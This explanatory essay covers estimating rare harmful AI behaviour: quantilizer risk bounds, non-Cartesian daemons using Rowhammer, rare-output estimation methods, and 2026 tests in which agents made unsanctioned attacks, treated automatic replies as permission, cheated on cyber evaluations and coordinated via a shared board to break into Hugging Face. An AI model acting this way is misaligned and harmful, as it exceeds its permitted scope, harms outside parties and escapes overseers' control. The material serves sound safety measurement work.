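A commenter illustrated this with a cannabis brownie that would make the user more optimistic but less likely to succeed. The user expects a 99% chance of success. If this estimate is accurate and eating the brownie would ruin the project, the user has at most a 1% chance of eating it. The AI draws five actions from its model of the user and takes the one that leads to the most optimistic report, so the chance that it chooses the brownie is at most 5%. In the other cases, which make up at least 95%, the AI probably does something better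 than the user would have. Kosoy called this summary "about right".

The example also shows how selection could do harm. If the brownie accounts for the whole 1% chance of failure, five draws reduce the chance of success from 99% to about 95%. If it accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of that 1%, and the AI avoids every other kind of failure, the chance of success rises to about 99.5%. Five draws can help only if corruption causes less than about a fifth of the user's failures.

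Hard tasks pose a further problem, because the user expects to fail at most of them. Suppose the user has a 90% chance of eventual failure, and the AI quantilizes over the whole project with q = 0.1. If any of those failures could involve corruption, the bound on the probability of corruption is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The timeline avoids this problem if the user doesn't expect to fail soon. With a 0.1% chance of failure in the next day, one day of quantilizing has a corruption risk of at most 1%. If the AI uses that day to raise the chance of success without corruption from 10% to 12%, the overall chance of success is still at least 11.88%. The user then gives a new timeline, and the AI can repeat this.

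Daily risks still accumulate, and thirty days at 1% each could bring the total risk of corruption to 26%. The AI should therefore continue only while the expected gain exceeds the added risk. The calculation also assumes that the user's estimates are accurate and that the AI has a good model of the user. If the model overestimates the user's probability of taking a corrupting action by a factor of ten, the true risk can be ten times the bound based on the user's behaviour.

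### Objections to steering by reports

One commenter doubted that an AI could achieve much if it had to pass through situations that the user recognises as good. Chess programs beat people partly by playing moves that people think are bad. Even among moves that look good to people, many of the best may be good for reasons they don't understand. Kosoy replied that the AI could repeatedly steer a game towards positions that the user would rate highly but would need luck to reach. It would then play much better than the user, though not as well as an unrestricted program. Kosoy added that people can trust a move they don't understand if they know it came from an exhaustive search.

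The same commenter worried about repeated selection. Suppose an AI makes nine choices toward one distant goal and quantilizes each with q = 0.1. A particular sequence of nine actions can then become 10^9 times as likely, so an outcome with a base probability of 10^-9 could become certain. If the AI quantilized once over whole sequences with q = 0.1, the outcome could become at most ten times as likely. The commenter's example was an AI that wants to turn off the stars and finds a way to do it that doesn't frighten people.

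Kosoy answered that the AI in the proposal aims only for a good report from the user at the end of each short stretch, and has no such distant goal. The commenter accepted this but noted that the method then relies heavily on the user's estimates. If each stretch moves the user towards a disaster that looks like progress, good reports won't prevent it.

Another commenter objected that the AI can only do things the user might have done. Kosoy called this "the price of safety" and added that the limit would apply even if the user could in principle take any action, because some sequences of actions would be too unlikely for the AI to choose. Kosoy regarded the method mainly as evidence that a Hippocratic AI can exist. Kosoy later wrote that the original argument wasn't "100% right" and linked to an improved version.

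### When computation disturbs the computer

A quantilizer limits the risk from the plan it carries out, but it may cause harm while choosing that plan. Suppose it scores each candidate by running it as a program, and one candidate in a billion damages the computer when it runs. Scoring a million candidates then has a one in 1,000 chance of causing damage. For q = 10^-3, this is 1,000 times the limit on the risk from the chosen plan.

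Programs can affect hardware in ways their instructions don't specify. On some memory chips, rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the rows next to it, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker needs to know a lot about a computer's hardware and software to take it over this way. But if an agent runs enough random programs, one may happen to read the right rows by chance.

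Theories that treat an agent as separate from its world leave out this possibility. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, for example, assumes a "Cartesian boundary between agent and environment", so in its model an agent's calculations can't heat a chip or flip a bit.

Kosoy uses the boundary to distinguish two kinds of daemon, meaning a hypothesis or subprogram inside an AI that pursues its own goals. Cartesian daemons act through the AI's outputs, for instance by making a false prediction. Non-Cartesian daemons act on the computer itself while the AI is running them, and can do harm even if the AI never uses their predictions.

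Some AI systems may be vulnerable only to attacks on the computer they run on. Kosoy's example is a classifier that labels pictures as cats or dogs and sees the same kinds of pictures in use as in training. With only two labels, a Cartesian daemon would have to give many wrong answers to do any damage, and training would correct them. A system that writes long answers is more exposed, because a single answer can be harmful. If a daemon makes the system give a harmful answer once in ten million uses, there is about a 90% chance that none will appear in a million training examples, but a billion later uses would produce about 100. Limiting the system to a few labels and testing its answers carefully would not stop a daemon that flips bits in memory.

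Kosoy describes non-Cartesian daemons as notoriously difficult to handle and suggests two general defences. One is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The patterns of bits in memory then depend on a secret key, which makes it hard for a subprogram to choose them. The other is to apply a quantilizer to the choice of which programs the AI runs on an external computer. This limits the risk per run, but the bound on the total risk grows with the number of runs. For p = 10^-9 and q = 10^-3, the bound is p/q = 10^-6 per run, so the combined bound for a million runs is 1, which provides no guarantee.

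A third proposal lets the AI examine a hypothesis before running anything on its behalf. If the hypothesis looks hostile, the AI discards it before a daemon inside it can attack. This works only if the AI's core is too weak to carry out an attack without the external computer. Kosoy thinks the AI should also start with a realistic belief about side effects, such as that the vast majority of programs won't hack the computer. If it is too confident, it will run dangerous programs, and if it is too cautious, it will run nothing. Stronger hardware makes it easier to find a belief between these extremes.

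### The same surroundings with and without the agent

Kosoy's way of recognising hostile hypotheses also relies on imagining a change to the world. In each hypothesis, the AI looks for its precursors, which are other agents that could have prevented its program from ever running. If a precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the hypothesis is probably a hostile simulation, and the AI rejects it. This test changes another agent's behaviour and checks whether the AI's program still runs. Measuring the AI's own effect on the risk requires replacing the AI's program and checking whether the attack still happens.

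Relative risk makes this comparison directly. For example, a controller might have a safety bit in memory that keeps a valve closed. Stray faults flip the bit with a probability of 10^-9 per year. A harmless, idle program leaves this risk unchanged.

Now an agent that looks for better ways to control the valve takes its place. The agent writes random programs, runs each briefly and scores the result. Suppose one random program in 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12, reads the memory next to the safety bit often enough to flip it. The agent tests a million programs a second, or about 3.2 × 10^13 a year. On average, about 29 programs a year will therefore flip the bit, the first after about 13 days. The chance that the valve opens within a year is 1 − e^-29, which is practically 1.

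The agent's program makes the event about a billion times as likely, raising its probability from negligible to almost certain. Yet the system contains no attacker, and the agent may have no goal that opening the valve would serve. The program raises the probability simply by creating far more trials in which the event can happen by chance.

The relative risk also shows how many of the attacks depend on the agent. Let p0 be the probability of an attack with the harmless program, and p1 the probability with the agent's program. The surroundings that lead to an attack in both cases have a total probability of at most p0. Of all the attacks that occur with the agent's program, at least a share of

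1 − p0 / p1

would therefore not have occurred in the same surroundings with the harmless program. For a relative risk of 3, this is at least two-thirds. In the valve example, it is all but about one in a billion.

The agent's program and the Rowhammer flaw are both causes of the attack. If the engineers had used memory without the flaw, the risk would have stayed at about 10^-9 even with the same agent, so the flaw also has a relative risk of about a billion. Removing either the program or the flaw would prevent almost every attack.

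The comparison also does not show which feature of the program causes the danger. To find out, one can compare the agent with a version that runs the same random programs but ignores their scores. This version flips the bit just as often, so the danger in the valve example comes from running the programs rather than from choosing among them.

A relative risk of 1 can also hide a large effect. An agent's program might prevent every attack that would have occurred with the harmless program, but cause an equal number in other surroundings. The overall probability would be unchanged, although every attack that still occurred would depend on the agent. Detecting this requires comparing the two programs in each random initial state separately.

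## How often AI agents take rare harmful actions in tests

Many of today's AI agents are built around a language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The agent uses the model's output to run commands, edit files or browse the web. Its random initial state is the prompt and the computer or test environment it starts in, and the trained model corresponds to the agent's program. Nobody can tell which prompts will lead to harm by reading the billions of numbers that training sets in the model, so researchers have to run it to find out.

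Counting harmful runs works well for harm that occurs in one run out of ten, but soon becomes too expensive for rarer harm. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without harm. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per run for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a long hacking test. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would cost about half a billion dollars.

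### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare output with fewer model runs. They used three very small language models and eight kinds of random prompt, with every token drawn independently. The rare output was one particular next token. To learn the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind through each model, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. In that many runs, even a token with probability 10^-5 would appear only 0.66 times on average.

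One approach was importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the output appears only when two particular tokens are in two particular places, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being there. Ordinary sampling finds the output once in a million prompts. If the tester instead draws each token half the time, a quarter of the prompts produce the output. Those prompts are now 250,000 times as common as under ordinary sampling, so each counts as 1/250,000 of a hit, and the estimate is still one in a million.

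The other approach was to extrapolate from activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Wu and Hilton tried two versions. In the simpler one, they fitted a bell curve to how far the target token fell short of being chosen. In the better one, they split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, enough to contain some events with a probability of one in a billion.

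Both versions of importance sampling beat the recombined activations, which in turn beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. But importance sampling has to find prompts that trigger the event. In the example, a second, equally likely pair of tokens might also produce the output. If the new distribution almost never drew that pair, the estimate would nearly always be half the true value. Wu and Hilton give an extreme example, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. No feasible search will find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2^-256.

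Recombining activations can work without any trigger, but it assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, which isn't always true. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the resulting estimates for rare events are mostly too high. Their own method also works on activations, but reaches the rare event in stages. Each stage finds a score that, for example, a tenth of the activations reach, discards the rest, and makes varied copies of the survivors for the next stage, which uses a higher score. Nine such stages lead to an event with a probability of one in a billion. Multiplying the nine probabilities doesn't assume independence, because each is the chance of reaching one level given that the previous one was reached. Errors also multiply, so if the estimate at each stage were 10% too high, the final estimate would be about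 2.4 times the true value.

Whether the new method is better depends on which mistakes matter more. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where ln is the natural logarithm. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 on this scale, and one ten times too high costs only 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, so they had to adjust the estimates first, using true probabilities that a real tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is. When both kinds of error cost about the same, the staged method won on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates cost much more, recombination could win because it errs on the high side, which may suit someone who is auditing for catastrophes.

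These results all concern a single token from a small model. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer who feared a specific token could filter it out. The harms people worry about usually require long outputs or a series of actions, and neither study estimated how likely those are.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, studied the company's full-sized models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can produce a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. It is more informative than a pass or fail, since two prompts that both passed may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion.

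The forecast uses only the riskiest prompts in the sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The scaling rule is

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants fitted to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample. The left side is the surprise of the harmful answer in nats, and it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The following figures are invented, with the first two rows measured and the other two forecast:

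| Prompts, n | Surprise of the riskiest, in nats | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 × 10^-9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 × 10^-5 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly find no failures here, but 100,000 prompts would probably include one that fails about once in a dozen tries. This forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second measurement had been 12 nats instead of 10, the figure in the last row would be 1.3% instead of 8%.

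Jones and colleagues tested the rule on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances and on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For the multiple-choice questions, they randomly varied the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. They mostly used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and they made some forecasts for up to 500,000. They compared the rule with a method that fits a standard curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest.

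| Forecast | Average error in powers of ten, tail method | The same, comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest request for dangerous instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Riskiest system prompt for a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

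An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The tail method's forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for the other method, so it is less likely to make an agent seem safer than it is.

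The third row of the table covers the risk that many prompts could each look safe but together make a harmful answer likely.

The rule assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but attackers adapt their prompts to the model, and users find new purposes for it. The rule also needs the sample to contain some trace of the danger. A model that misbehaved only on one random 40-bit password would leave no trace in the tail of 1,000 ordinary prompts, so the fitted line couldn't account for it. Jones and colleagues expected the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they couldn't check this because measuring the true answer would take too much computation.

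### Ten runs out of 122

By 2026 some harmful actions had become common enough to count directly. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks, to compare the networks as tests of hacking skill. It deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

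Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The same calculation for each model shows how little the overall rate means:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
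| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% figure is an average over the models AISI happened to test, weighted by the number of runs of each. More runs of Mythos 5 would have raised it.

The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, which they weren't. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The runs therefore provide less information than 122 independent trials would. If they provided only as much information as 40 independent trials, the interval around 8.2% would widen to about 3% to 21%. The equivalent number of independent trials is unknown and could be below 40, since the whole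 cluster might not have happened without the first agent.

The conditions of the test probably raised the rate. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour, although some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The result does show that agents can behave this way without being told to deceive or to attack outsiders, though a single case would have been enough to show this.

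### Several models in one environment

A later AISI test compared three OpenAI models in a simulation that couldn't reach any live system. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the task's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

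All three models faced the same environment, with the same difficulty, temptations and task wording, so the difference between their rates comes from the models, apart from chance. Astra's attack rate was about 4.6 times Sol's, but the uncertainty in that ratio depends on the number of runs. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits the percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The ratio would then have a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 15, so Astra's rate would almost certainly be higher than Sol's, though possibly not by much.

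A higher rate of completed attacks doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more inclined to attack, because failed attempts aren't counted. In the hacking test with the $168 runs, both GPT-6 Astra and its successor broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The models had been told to break in, so the test measured only skill. Skill may also explain some of Astra's lead over Sol in the simulation. But Help Net Security also reports that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, not just completed attacks.

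Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person answering "no" might have lowered Astra's attack rate, but could not have affected Sol or GPT-5.5, which never asked for permission. Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

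The test ran with the cyber classifiers off, so its results can't be used to determine the attack rates of the products customers use, or the ratio between those rates. For example, if the classifiers stopped 99% of Astra's attacks and 90% of Sol's, Astra's rate would fall to 0.29% and Sol's to 0.63%, reversing their order. The classifiers might also change what an agent does next, since a blocked agent may give up or look for another way. AISI also cautions that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

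OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra getting about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI ran both models through a simulation of 54,218 of its internal programming tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. The gap is too large to be chance if the flags were independent.

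Both results can be right, because the agents' relative risk depends on the initial states as well as on their programs. Most programming tasks offer little reason to attack, whereas AISI's simulation put the agent in a situation that resembled earlier incidents. As a rough illustration, if a company's work mixed the two kinds of task and a flag were as bad as a completed attack, Astra would cause less trouble overall than Sol as long as fewer than about one task in 320 resembled AISI's, and more trouble above that share. Astra did better than Sol overall on the programming tasks, but it got more flags for searching for credentials.

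The rates for Sol alone vary by a factor of more than 90. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports another rate, from a set of AISI cyber evaluations in which every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. AISI counted as cheating any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the goal.

| Test | What counted | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations | An attempt to cheat | 12.6% of tests |
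| AISI's simulation | A completed attack on outside software | 6.3% of runs |
| AISI's 122 runs with live internet | At least one unsanctioned action | 2.9% of runs |
| OpenAI's programming tasks | A flag for serious misbehaviour | 0.13% of tasks |

Each of these rates applies to one kind of event in one setting, so none of them is Sol's overall rate of misbehavior. A forecast for another use has to start from the test most similar to that use.

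### Copies that communicate

A rate measured on one agent at a time can also mislead when many agents run at once. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the break-in. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Each ran in its own sealed-off environment, but they exchanged messages through an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

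Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester had examined such agents one by one and found that one in 1,000 starts an attack. If 1,200 agents acted independently, 1.2 of them would attack on average, and the probability that 700 or more did so would be about 10^-1748. Now let every agent read a shared board and join any attack announced there with a probability of 58%. One starter is then enough. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 starts an attack is

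1 − 0.999^1200

or about 70%, and when that happens roughly 700 take part. The individual test gave a correct answer, but about agents with nothing on the board to read. The first agent's message becomes part of the initial state for all the others.

Communication therefore makes failures coincide and also raises their average number, whereas identical code only made the valve controllers' failures coincide. In the message board example, the average number of attackers rises from 1.2 to nearly 500. To calculate the higher average, the tester would need the attack probabilities for agents in contact with one another, which nobody measured.

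Whether one bad agent stays an isolated case depends on how many others it recruits. If each attacking agent recruits an average of 0.5 others, an attack involves two agents on average. At 0.9 recruits each, it involves ten. Above one, the attack can spread through the whole group, as a replicator does in a soup of random programs. A message board makes this easy because one message reaches every agent. If 1,200 agents read it, the average number of recruits exceeds one when each reader has just over a 1 in 1,200 chance of joining.

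The same problem affects safeguards that use one copy of a model to check another. If each copy has a 1% chance of approving a harmful action, two independent checks would let it through once in 10,000 times. But if the copies respond to the same misleading message, or one persuades the other, the chance can be as high as 1%, and the individual rates alone don't establish a tighter limit.

The Hugging Face attack counts as a single trial when estimating how often groups of agents attack, even though it involved 1,200 agents. Of those agents, 58% joined, and the usual formula would give an interval of 55% to 61%. That interval is too narrow, because the next group might have no board or no starter, and then almost none of its agents would join. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such groups attack, a tester would need about 300 groups without an attack, or 360,000 agents, and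 would have to keep each group from finding anything that an earlier one had left behind.
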